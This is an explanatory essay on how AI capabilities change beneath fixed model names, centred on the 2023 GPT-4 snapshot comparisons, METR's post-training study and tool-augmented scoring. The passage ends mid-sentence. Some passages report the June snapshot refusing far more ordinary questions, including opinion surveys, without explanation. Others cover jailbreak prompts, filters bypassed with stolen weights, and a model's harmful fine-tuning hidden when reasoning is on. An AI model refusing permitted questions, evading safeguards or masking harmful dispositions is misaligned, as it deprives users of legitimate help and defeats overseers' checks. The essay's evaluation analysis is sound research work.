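# Incremental AI model releases and the tracking of capability progress

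## What a model name covers and what can change beneath it

Large language models are programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to them under names like GPT-4 or Claude Opus. A new headline name usually comes with a launch event and a round of published tests. After the launch, developers may retrain the model and keep its name, connect it to a web browser, let it compute for longer before it answers, or release a decimal version with a short note. What people can do with "GPT-4" may therefore change a good deal between big announcements. Anyone who follows AI progress only through those announcements, as some forecasters and lawmakers do, will tend to misjudge it.

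### The pause letter and Altman's reply

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the letter in April, speaking by video link to an event at MIT. He said an earlier version had claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not, and won't for some time," he said, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says There's No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet*. The letter now contains no mention of GPT-5, so the claim about an earlier version rests on his word. He added that OpenAI was doing "other things on top of GPT-4", which raised safety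 issues that the letter had "totally left out".

Altman didn't list the other things. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) suggests he probably meant ChatGPT plugins, which gave GPT-4 internet access and new ways to run code. Altman also told the MIT audience that the era of giant models was ending and that "we'll make them better in other ways" (Meyer, 2023, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*).

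Altman was right, though the point was also convenient for him. The signatories had asked laboratories to pause only the "training" of systems "more powerful" than GPT-4, and had given no way to measure power. It was therefore unclear whether a retrained GPT-4 that wrote better code would count. A laboratory could also have connected the finished model to a browser during the pause, because that takes no new training run. The signatories had asked for some of this work themselves. They wanted laboratories to step back from "ever-larger" models and make existing systems "more accurate", among other improvements, and a more accurate GPT-4 is in most respects a more capable one.

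Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 within six months, and in June he said "we are nowhere close to it". These reassurances could also be true and still leave listeners with little idea of what OpenAI's products would be able to do by the end of the year. Digital Trends, citing The Verge, noted that people commonly assume a higher version number means a more powerful product, as with phones.

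### Checkpoints, snapshots, aliases and the rest

Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called its weights, to improve its output. A *checkpoint* is a copy of those weights saved at some point in training. OpenAI released one checkpoint of GPT-4 in March 2023 and an updated one that June.

A *snapshot* is a checkpoint that a developer serves under a fixed, dated identifier, such as gpt-4-0613 for the June version of GPT-4. An *alias* is a name that the developer can point at a different checkpoint at any time. A programmer who requests plain "gpt-4", or someone who picks "GPT-4" from a menu in ChatGPT, gets whichever version OpenAI has assigned to that name. A *generation* is a release that the developer presents as a new headline version, such as GPT-5 after GPT-4. That decision is as much about presentation as about technology. When asked about GPT-5 in March 2024, Altman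 spoke of "a GPT-5-like model called that, or not called that" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Sam Altman*).

The last two terms concern what surrounds the weights. A language model only takes in text (and often images) and returns text. The *harness*, often called a scaffold, is the software around the model that feeds it information, runs its tools and manages its memory. If GPT-4 produces a search query, the harness runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The *system* is the whole package a user interacts with: model, instructions, tools, harness and computing budget. ChatGPT with GPT-4 selected and browsing switched on is one system. The same snapshot called by another company's program with no tools attached is a different system, and it may do noticeably worse on questions about yesterday's football results.

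Aliases cause the most trouble. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) collects the rules that providers publish about them. Anthropic says its aliases "update over time", and Google says its auto-updated alias always points to the latest stable Gemini. DeepSeek has offered the name deepseek-chat continuously since May 2024 while updating the model behind it through several versions. Only two of the nine providers in the study published a central list showing which snapshot each alias currently points to.

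Old checkpoints also become hard to access. When Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared GPT-5 with GPT-4, it could not obtain results for the original March 2023 release on several tests. For two of them, it used gpt-4-0613 instead and disclosed the substitution, which the label "GPT-4" alone would have hidden.

### What can change while the name stays the same

*Capability* is what a system can do when someone prompts it well, while *behaviour* is what it does in response to a given prompt. If a model starts to decline medical questions, its behaviour has changed, but it may still be as capable of answering them as before.

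Abraham and Bucknall sort the possible changes by layer. Changes to the weights belong to the model layer. Most others, including changes to instructions, tools, routing and filters, belong to what they call the system layer. The surface layer covers differences between a company's chatbot and its programming interface, as well as mid-session switches between models. They observe that current governance frameworks mostly apply to the model layer, while many changes happen in other layers.

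| What the developer changes | Effect on capability | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, through more training or through compression to save money | Yes, up or down | Yes |
| System instructions, the standing text that the developer places before a conversation | Small: they mostly steer abilities the model already has | Yes |
| Tools, such as a browser or a code runner | Yes: the system can look up or compute what the model alone could not | Yes |
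| Harness | Yes: better memory management, for example, lets long tasks reach their end | Yes |
| Thinking budget, the computation a model may spend before it answers | Yes, chiefly on hard problems | Yes |
| Routing between models | Only if it brings a stronger model within reach or puts one out of reach | Yes: the same question may go to a different model |
| Safeguards, such as filters that block certain requests | None on the model; they limit what an ordinary user can get from the system | Yes |

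Routing is one of the arguable entries. In August 2025, OpenAI gave several models the single name GPT-5. The system card, quoted in Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress*, describes a fast model for most questions, a deeper reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them in real time. OpenAI trains the router continuously, partly on data about when users switch models by hand. So "GPT-5" in ChatGPT never referred to a single checkpoint, and the share of questions that reach the stronger model can change from week to week while the name stays the same. Whether that counts as a change in capability depends on the user. If the router starts sending fewer questions to the reasoning model, people who rely on the default have, in effect, a weaker system, while people who can select the reasoning model directly lose nothing.

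A model's score also depends on its thinking budget. Altman told Fridman in 2024 that a system should "allocate more compute to harder problems". When a developer builds models this way, the same set of weights has a range of scores, depending on how much computation the tester allows.

Whether to count safeguards when assessing a model's capabilities depends on the purpose of the assessment. Filters matter for estimating what the public can do with the model today, but not for estimating what thieves could do with stolen weights, because thieves would bypass them. When a developer relaxes a filter, users gain an ability that the model already had, without any new training.

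### Two yardsticks that don't depend on names

If model names are a poor guide to capability, progress has to be measured another way. The first of two common measures is the *time horizon*, developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR assembles tasks, mostly in software and related technical work, and establishes how long each takes a skilled person. It then runs an AI system on the tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon is *h*, the task length at which the chance of success is one half. If *h* is 60 minutes and β is 1, the system succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Task length always refers to how long a person takes, so the AI may finish an "hour-long"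 task in three minutes. A one-hour horizon also does not guarantee that the AI can do any particular hour of someone's job.

Epoch AI reports that, by this measure, GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 by a factor of 36, and GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by a factor of 25. The pace was similar despite the smaller second factor, with a doubling every six months or so in both cases. The first gain was a little over five doublings in 34 months, and the second was about 4.6 doublings in 29 months.

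The second yardstick is the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, a single score per model that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Epoch combines them because a single benchmark stops distinguishing between models once their scores approach the maximum. OpenAI's o3 reached 93% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its o4-mini reached 99% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, which leaves little room on either test to measure better models. Epoch assumes that each model *m* has one underlying ability *C*, that each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, and that the model's expected score is 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*))). It then finds the values that best fit all the known results together. Two models can be compared without having taken the same tests, provided that other models link them by having taken some of each,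 so Epoch can place GPT-4 and its distant successors on one scale. The units are arbitrary, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. A single score also hides uneven abilities, and an update that makes a model much better only at breaking into computers might barely change its ECI.

On both measures, each result applies to a specific checkpoint, harness and budget rather than to a model name, and a different setup can produce a different number.

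### Small steps on purpose

OpenAI releases its models in frequent steps as a matter of policy, which it calls iterative deployment. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published shortly before the pause letter, which quotes it, explains why. OpenAI uses artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to mean AI systems generally smarter than humans. It argued that planning for AGI in a vacuum is very hard because most expert predictions about AI have been wrong. It would rather release weaker systems first and learn from their failures while the stakes are fairly low than face a situation with "one shot to get it right". OpenAI also argued that a gradual transition gives institutions time to understand the technology and write rules for it. It said it would significantly change its plans if the harms of deployment came to outweigh the benefits.

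A later statement, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, makes the point more strongly. If AGI were going to arrive in one jump, the only way to practice for it would be to treat today's systems with extreme caution. OpenAI says it reasoned this way when it initially withheld GPT-2 in 2019. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, each of which teaches developers how to make the next one safe. On that view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, liked most of the document but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2.

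Altman gave his most candid account of OpenAI's iterative release policy to Fridman in March 2024, when he conceded that it wasn't quite working. He said progress felt "pretty continuous" from inside the company, and Fridman replied that it looked like leaps from outside. "AI and surprise don't go together," Altman said. The goal was "not to have shock updates to the world", so perhaps OpenAI should release "even more iteratively". Fridman suggested versions 4.71 and 4.72, and pointed out that people like milestones. Altman agreed, and said OpenAI was getting this "a little bit wrong".

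Progress is harder to notice when it comes in small steps. When GPT-5 came out, Interconnects observed that progress on tests had felt slow for a while because releases were so frequent and each step so small, though "lots of small steps make for big change". Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* helps explain why GPT-4 had seemed so dramatic by contrast. The public had been using ChatGPT, whose underlying technology was already about a year old at its launch, so GPT-4 delivered a backlog of progress all at once. Competing companies then began to release models almost as soon as they had trained them, and no backlog could build up. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Zvi's essay on the GPT-5 launch, *GPT-5*, judged the gain between April 2024 and April 2025 larger than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although OpenAI released no new whole-number GPT version in that year.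 His judgment covers usefulness as well as test scores, and others may weigh these differently.

If each update lengthened a system's time horizon by 10%, few users would notice any single change, but after ten updates the horizon would be 2.6 times as long. A reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one will find ten minor changes. To see the total, the reviewer has to compare the latest version with the last one that somebody tested thoroughly. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, see this problem in systems that companies use only in-house, which staff can retrain continuously without a release date to prompt a new review. Under the European rules they examine, a material change in capabilities requires a new assessment, and the provider decides what is material.

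Politicians can draw the wrong lesson too. *The biggest fallout from GPT-5's botched launch* raises the worry that each lacklustre release will help people who call the whole field hype, and will undo the concern that earlier models had created. The size of a step also doesn't show how close the system already was to something dangerous. *Staged release*, an essay on releasing a model narrowly before releasing it widely, argues that there is little need to smooth out small jumps for now, but that this will probably change once smallish advances could enable catastrophic misuse.

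Two further objections are about pace. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025), which gives its author's views and not the institute's, points out that forecasters use "continuous" for progress that follows its past trend, which can still be extremely fast. OpenAI expects the world to become more different from today's than today's is from the 1500s, with the transformation starting within a few years. Being able to predict such a change doesn't make it manageable. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* raises the worry that releasing products speeds up the race between companies and so uses up the time that gradual release should provide.

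OpenAI doesn't directly answer the small-steps objection in either of its two statements. It comes closest in the later one, where it promises to take "incremental steps, while measuring and testing continuously", before and after deployment. That would be a good answer if OpenAI measured against a fixed baseline and outsiders could see the measurements. The alternative to small steps is to release the same progress all at once, which would be easier to notice and harder to adapt to. But OpenAI names no baseline in that passage and doesn't say how large a change must be before it restarts testing from the beginning.

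## GPT-4 in March and June 2023: whether the update made it better or worse

OpenAI first updated GPT-4 three months after releasing it. On 13 June 2023 it announced a new snapshot, gpt-4-0613, and on 27 June it moved the alias "gpt-4" to that snapshot. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) describes the snapshot as "an updated and improved model". Its main new feature was function calling. OpenAI had trained the model to recognise when a request needed an outside program, such as one that sends email, and to reply in a form the program could read.

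Developers could keep using the March snapshot by requesting gpt-4-0314, so for a time outsiders could put the same question to both versions and compare the answers. Two groups did so, and their results seem to disagree. In July 2023, three academics reported that GPT-4 had become much worse at some tasks. In March 2024, METR reported that OpenAI's post-training had raised GPT-4's success on a set of practical tasks from 5% to 30%.

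### What Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested

Lingjiao Chen and James Zou of Stanford and Matei Zaharia of Berkeley gave identical prompts to the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. The first version of their paper, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, covered four tasks, and a later revision added more. The paper appeared in the Harvard Data Science Review (Price, 2024, *Journal Article*).

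The best-known test concerned prime numbers. Each prompt named a number, asked whether it was prime, and told the model to think step by step before answering yes or no in square brackets. In the revised paper, the March snapshot of GPT-4 answered 84% of these questions correctly and the June snapshot 51%. Other results for GPT-4 went in both directions:

| Task | March | June | Likely main reason for the change |
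|---|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84% | 51% | June mostly skipped the step-by-step reasoning |
| Counting "happy" numbers, with step-by-step reasoning requested | 83.6% | 35.2% | The same |
| Code that runs exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% | June added formatting marks around the code |
| Code that passes its tests once the extra text is gone | 52% | 70% | Better code |
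| Questions that need several searches, through an agent | 1.2% | 37.8% | March often broke the format that the agent's harness required |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% | Unclear |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21% | 5% | More refusals |
| The same questions inside a "jailbreak" prompt | 78% | 31% | More refusals |
| Opinion-survey questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% | More refusals |

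The happy-number test is less well known than the prime test but more informative. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 19 leads to 82, 68, 100 and then 1. Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the models to count the happy numbers in a short interval, with and without a request for step-by-step reasoning. Without the request, GPT-4 scored 27% in March and 32% in June, so the update did not reduce its accuracy. The request raised the March snapshot's accuracy by 56.6 percentage points but the June snapshot's by only 3.2. In June, GPT-4 usually answered that the interval contained exactly one happy number.

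GPT-3.5 often moved the opposite way. It became much better at the prime test, and step-by-step reasoning, which lowered its score by 1.6 points in March, raised it by 20.6 points in June. It also answered slightly more of the sensitive questions, up from 2% in March to 8% in June. OpenAI updated both models on the same day, so neither the claim that it was making its products worse nor the claim that it was making them safer fits both models.

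### Why the first version reported a fall from 97.6% to 2.4%

The first version of the paper reported much larger changes on the prime test, with GPT-4's accuracy falling from 97.6% to 2.4% and GPT-3.5's rising from 7.4% to 86.8%. Those results made headlines. They came from a set of 500 numbers, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* correctly reported, but Confino (2023), in *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple…*, presented them as success rates on one number, 17077.

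All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100% and one that always answered no would have scored zero. The test therefore couldn't distinguish a model that had lost the ability to check for primes from one that had only changed its default answer.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed this out within days in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. They tested the same snapshots on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. The March snapshot of GPT-4 almost always guessed that these were prime as well, and the June snapshot almost always guessed composite. GPT-3.5 did the reverse. They concluded that all four models were "equally awful" at the task and that the update had only changed which answer each one guessed. Kapoor speculated to Scientific American that OpenAI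 might have fine-tuned GPT-4 on fewer primes and more composites after March. OpenAI declined to comment on the paper.

More broadly, they objected that Chen, Zaharia and Zou had measured behaviour, while readers took the results to be about capability. They argued that a model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, the long and expensive first stage, which developers don't repeat. Fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and it changes which capabilities the model displays in response to a given prompt. Regular updates should therefore change behaviour a good deal and capability very little.

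In the code test, Chen, Zaharia and Zou counted a program as a success only if an online judge accepted the model's reply exactly as written. The June snapshot tended to wrap its code in marks that make it display neatly in a chat window, and the judge rejected those replies. Narayanan and Kapoor also objected that this penalized the newer model for formatting meant to be more helpful, and that nobody had checked whether the code itself was right.

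### Which findings survive the reply

The fall from 97.6% to 2.4% is not a valid measure of mathematical ability. The coding result reversed when Chen, Zaharia and Zou removed the extra text for their revised paper, with the June snapshot passing on 70% of problems and the March snapshot on 52%. There were only 50 problems, all from LeetCode's "easy" category, so the difference is nine problems, and luck could account for some of it. The result does not support the idea that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

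The revised prime test is harder to dismiss because it includes composite numbers. If half the numbers were prime, a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%. The June snapshot scored 51%, about what it would get by always answering no. The March snapshot scored 84%, which suggests it could tell primes from composites to some extent.

That seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that the March snapshot was guessing too. The results probably differ because they used harder numbers, excluding any with a factor below 30 to stop models from taking shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. About 95% of the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 have such a factor, so they tested only the hardest 5%. The revised paper includes easier cases, such as 4323, which is 3 times 1441. The March snapshot got that one wrong, after stating that the division left a remainder.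 A model that recognizes many easy composites but misses nearly all the hard ones would produce both sets of results.

The reported loss of step-by-step reasoning also held up when Narayanan and Kapoor tested it. The June snapshot often replied with only a yes or no, despite being told to reason step by step. They thought this made little difference because the March snapshot's reasoning was mostly for show. In one answer, it listed the possible factors of 19997 and said that none of them divided the number, without doing any division. They acknowledged that writing out the remainder for each factor would be clear evidence of reasoning. Some of the March answers in the revised paper come close to this. For 2647, the model calculated twelve quotients and got eleven right.

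The happy-number results also suggest that the March snapshot's reasoning contributed to its answers. Asking it to reason raised its accuracy from 27% to nearly 84%, which would be unlikely if the reasoning were only for show. The June snapshot may have lost this ability, or it may only have stopped using it in response to that particular wording. To find out, a tester would have to try other prompts that might make it reason again, but Chen, Zaharia and Zou kept their prompts fixed.

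I would put less weight on the revised paper's general claim that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions. In one test, which asked for a yes-or-no answer in square brackets, compliance fell from 99.5% to 0.5% because the June snapshot capitalised the first letter of the answer, although it did use the brackets. The agent that answered questions by searching Wikipedia worked far better in June, largely because the March snapshot had not followed the format its harness required. There is better evidence that the June snapshot had trouble with combined instructions. It followed "add a comma to each word" and "remove quotations" about as well as before when they were given separately, but its accuracy fell by 24% when they were combined.

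Nobody disputes the increase in refusals, and OpenAI may well have wanted it, at least for sensitive questions. But the paper notes that the June snapshot also stopped explaining its refusals, and its replies to sensitive questions shrank from over 600 characters to about 140.

The paper documents large changes in GPT-4's behaviour but gives only weak evidence that it lost capability. The researchers were mostly careful about this distinction. Zaharia confirmed that they weren't accusing OpenAI of deliberately degrading GPT-4 to save money, which was a popular rumour. Zou told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse overall. OpenAI conceded in July that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse", and extended support for the March snapshot from September 2023 to at least June 2024.

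Narayanan and Kapoor said that when prompts stop working, people who have built something on GPT-4 gain nothing from hearing that the ability still exists and needs a different prompt. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, doubted that GPT-4 had declined at all and thought people were noticing more of its flaws as the novelty wore off. He complained that OpenAI published so little about what it had changed. "The lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here," he said (quoted in Willison, 2023, *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*).

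### What users preferred

LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) compared the two snapshots by user preference. Visitors to the website see answers from two models and vote for the better one, and the organisers turn the votes into ratings like those of chess players. The March snapshot scored 1201 and the June snapshot 1152. Under the usual chess formula, a 49-point gap means that users would prefer the March answer about 57% of the time.

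LMSYS, which ran the site, had at first pooled the votes for both versions under the single name "GPT-4", so the automatic switch on 27 June changed the model partway through its records. LMSYS also warned that the gap might come from a change in who was voting, or from the March snapshot never having been compared with the models added after July. To check, it put the March snapshot back on the site, and the results still held up after 1,000 new votes. GPT-3.5's rating barely changed between its March and June versions.

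The votes are decent evidence that users preferred the March snapshot. They are a poor measure of capability, since people may vote against a refusal or a curt reply even when the model could have completed the task.

### METR's experiment

METR compared snapshots for a different reason. After an evaluator judges a model safe, the developer may improve it through further training before the next round of tests, or thieves may steal the weights and improve them. Evaluators should leave a margin for such improvements, and METR wanted a rough idea of how wide it should be.

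METR assembled 195 tasks in 12 families. Some involved programming or operating computers, such as building a simple web service, repairing a faulty server or keeping a program running while another tried to shut it down. Question-answering and reasoning tasks made up 61% of the weighting, more than METR would have liked. None of the tasks was in itself a test of dangerous abilities.

METR then built four harnesses of increasing complexity. The "basic" one let the model run commands and Python code by writing its actions as plain text. The "chat" one used OpenAI's message format and the new function calling. A third added tools for browsing, editing files, viewing images and organising the model's reasoning. The fourth had the model propose eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best.

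In the basic harness, GPT-4's base model succeeded on 5±2% of the tasks and the June snapshot on 30±6%. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which METR calculated by resampling the tasks. METR reports the gain as 26 points, presumably from unrounded figures, and found it comparable to the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best harness. METR's work on the harness then raised the June snapshot's score to 38±6%, but that increase was not statistically significant.

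The 26-point gain combines the effects of the June update and the extensive post-training OpenAI had done before the March release. It is measured from the base model, the model as it exists after pre-training and before any fine-tuning. The base model continues text rather than holding a conversation, and it isn't what the public received in March. METR ran the March snapshot in the same harness, but shows its score only as a point on a chart, without stating the number.

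The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured the change from March to June, mostly on single questions with fixed prompts. METR's headline figure covers the whole change from the base model to the June version, on tasks that take several actions. GPT-4 could have gained most of the 26 points before March and then changed between March and June in the mixed way that Chen, Zaharia and Zou describe.

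METR's result complicates the claim that pre-training creates a model's capabilities and fine-tuning only brings them out. On that view, the base model could already do whatever the June snapshot could, given a good enough prompt. METR gives some support to this, since it spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model and thinks more effort would narrow the gap. But if an ability takes months of OpenAI's work to bring out, it is not available in practice until somebody has done that work. An evaluator who wants to know what the system will do next year has to account for such work.

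METR gives another reason, besides the weak effort on the base model, why its numbers may be too high. It chose tasks that it expected to separate these particular agents, and for some task families it first checked that an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo could solve at least a few of the tasks. A more even spread of difficulty might have shown smaller differences.

Other limits may have led METR to understate the gains from post-training. OpenAI had presumably trained its models more for common tasks than for dangerous ones, so easy improvements may remain in the areas that matter most for safety. METR had no access to GPT-4's weights and could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's restricted service. It did not try some obvious techniques, such as training the model on human demonstrations. It had also put more effort into its GPT-4 agents than its GPT-3.5 agents, which may have exaggerated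 the gap between the two models and made the post-training gain look smaller by comparison.

METR took the 8-point gain as tentative evidence that a competently fine-tuned model is hard to improve dramatically. But if we treat the two scores as independent, the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points, and 16 points on a base of 30% would be an increase of more than half. METR also expected "substantial headroom to remain".

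### What a fair before-and-after test needs

Someone who runs a product on GPT-4 wants to know whether the existing prompts will still work after an update, and should test them unchanged. To find out what the updated model can do, a tester should put equal effort into finding the best prompt and harness for each version separately. Much of the argument in 2023 came from testing unchanged prompts and treating the results as a measure of what the model could do.

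A tester comparing two versions of a model should request each by its dated name and use the same settings for both. The questions should have a mix of right answers, so that a model can't score well by always giving the same one. The tester should also score format and substance separately. *RobuNFR* (2025), a study of code generation, shows why one score isn't enough. It compares dated snapshots of models, including GPT-4o's from May and August 2024. Between those two, the share of correct programs changed by 0.9% on one standard test and not at all on another, but across the models in the study, qualities such as readability and reliability changed unevenly from one version to the next.

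Testing with only one prompt can also mislead. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines models that judge whether a document answers a search query. GPT-5 mini got wrong 28.0% of the judgments that GPT-4o mini had got right with one prompt, and 11.5% with another. The smaller version change from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash lost only 2.3% of correct judgments with the first prompt, though the second prompt generally produced more losses.

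Those percentages count individual answers, which an average conceals. GPT-4's score on the medical questions fell by 4.2 points between March and June, but 12.2% of its answers changed. For that to happen, the update must have turned between 4 and 8 right answers in every hundred into wrong ones, while correcting up to 4 others. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call an answer that goes from right to wrong a negative flip, and define the negative flip rate as

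NFR = Pr(new version wrong | old version right).

In tests on updates to openly available models, no single warning sign best predicted such flips for every task and update. On one small programming benchmark, each update failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems that the previous version had solved.

Models also vary from one run to the next, so some answers would change without an update. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test on one day and failed one the next. The paper takes this as a sign of a silent change to the infrastructure, but a single failure could just as well be chance. Repeated runs of an unchanged model show how much its answers vary by chance. Chen, Zaharia and Zou made this comparison for their opinion survey. Two runs of the March GPT-3.5 snapshot disagreed on 2.8% of answers, and two runs of the June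 snapshot disagreed on 7.0%. Between the two snapshots, 27% of answers changed, far more than chance would explain.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this the closest published counterpart to his "null test", in which two samples of one model should show no difference. He also asks both versions the same questions and compares them on each one, which removes the noise from differences in question difficulty. When he finds no change, he reports how large a change the method could have missed.

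A tester who tries an updated model at only one reasoning setting could miss a change that users at another setting would see. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew when reasoning was switched off, but with reasoning on they looked no worse than those of a model trained on good advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. Kaplan produced these changes on purpose, in two small models, so commercial updates may behave differently.

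Researchers still rarely meet this standard for deployed models. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through an alias. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. None of the studies he reviews on changes in deployed models, including that one and the GPT-4 paper, states how small a change it could have detected.

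## Tools added to an existing model: ChatGPT plugins and GPT-6 Astra's two scores

OpenAI's June 2023 update gave GPT-4 new weights. Three months earlier, the company had begun extending ChatGPT by connecting the model to other software. Such additions are hard to compare with a new generation because they may help enormously with one task and not at all with another. They also make it less clear what a model's score measures. In September 2026, for example, the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same benchmark on the same day.

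### Plugins, browsing and code execution

OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT on 23 March 2023, nine days after it released GPT-4. A plugin connected the chatbot to another company's service. Expedia's plugin, for example, searched for flights and hotels, and Wolfram's did calculations and looked up data. OpenAI also supplied two tools of its own, a web browser and a code interpreter that ran Python programs in a sealed-off environment and could work on uploaded files. In May OpenAI opened browsing and more than 70 plugins to all ChatGPT Plus subscribers, and the code interpreter followed in July.

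Developers can also remove tools. OpenAI switched off its browser in early July 2023 after finding that it sometimes displayed web pages in full against their owners' wishes. It brought the browser back in September. In August, most subscribers could use GPT-4 to run programs, which they couldn't do in June, but they could no longer use OpenAI's browser. OpenAI retired plugins in spring 2024.

ChatGPT uses a tool by exchanging text with its harness. Suppose someone asks how many days old the British prime minister is:

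1. The harness places a description of each available tool in the model's input, with the form that a request must take.
2. The model reads the question along with these descriptions. Instead of answering, it writes a request to search for the prime minister's date of birth.
3. The harness recognises the request, pauses the model and runs the search.
4. The harness adds the result to the model's input as text.
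5. The model continues from there. It may write a short program to count the days, in which case the harness runs that too and returns the result, or it may answer.

Adding tools to an existing model does not change its weights. But the model has to recognise when it needs a tool, choose a suitable one and write the request correctly. A model that has not been trained to do this will often fail, so OpenAI trained the June 2023 snapshot in function calling.

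### GPT-4 with plugins that a person chose

In November 2023 Grégoire Mialon and colleagues, from Meta, Hugging Face and AutoGPT, published *GAIA*, a benchmark of 466 questions for AI assistants. A patient person with a computer can answer nearly all of them. A typical question requires finding a fact on a web page or in an attached file, combining it with another fact and giving a short answer. Level 1 questions take about five steps and at most one tool, Level 2 take more steps and several tools, and Level 3 can take very long sequences of actions.

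| Who answered | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4 in AutoGPT, a harness that let it choose its own tools | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with plugins that a person chose | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |

Plugins more than tripled GPT-4's score on the first two levels. But ChatGPT's plugins had no programming interface, so the researchers entered each question by hand and chose GPT-4's tools for it, either the code interpreter or up to three suitable plugins. They called the result an "oracle" estimate of how GPT-4 might perform if something reliably chose the right tools for it. They warned that the result would be hard to reproduce because plugins kept changing.

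Choosing a tool is part of answering a question, so a person who picks a PDF reader for the model has already done one of the steps. When GPT-4 had to choose its own tools in AutoGPT, it gained much less on Level 1, and on Level 2 it did worse than with no tools. METR's work on its own harness, in which nobody picked tools for each question, also gave GPT-4 only a small and statistically uncertain gain.

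The plugin scores therefore overstate what an ordinary subscriber could get from GPT-4 in 2023. They were more useful as a forecast, since developers were likely to automate the choice of tools. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, chose between a browser and a command line by itself.

### Converting a tool into training compute

A gain of 21 points on GAIA's easiest questions may or may not be a bigger advance than a gain of five points on a mathematics exam. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a plain model's training compute to match the model with the enhancement. If *p*(*C*) is the score of a plain model trained as efficiently as possible with compute *C*, and *p\**(*C*) is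 the score of the same model with a tool, the gain is the factor *g* for which

*p*(*gC*) = *p\**(*C*).

Suppose each tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points on some benchmark, and a browser adds 7. Without the browser, the model would need 10^0.7 times the compute to gain those 7 points, so *g* is about 5. In general, if tenfold compute adds *s* points and the tool adds Δ, then *g* = 10^(Δ/*s*).

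The result is very sensitive to *s*. On a benchmark where tenfold compute adds only 2 points, a tool that adds the same 7 points has a compute-equivalent gain of about 3,200. A huge figure may mean that the enhancement is powerful, or that extra training compute is a poor way to improve at that task. Errors in measuring the tool's benefit are also magnified. If the browser's benefit in the first example could be anywhere from 5 to 9 points, *g* could be anywhere from about 3 to 8.

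Davidson and colleagues took results from published papers rather than running their own experiments. They often calculated only a minimum for the gain from an enhancement, by finding a small enhanced model that beat a larger plain one. Toolformer, for example, has 6.7 billion weights and was fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. It outperformed GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so on those tests the tools were worth more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. On question answering, Toolformer beat a different model that had taken seven times its compute, so the minimum there was only 7.

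They sorted enhancements into five types:

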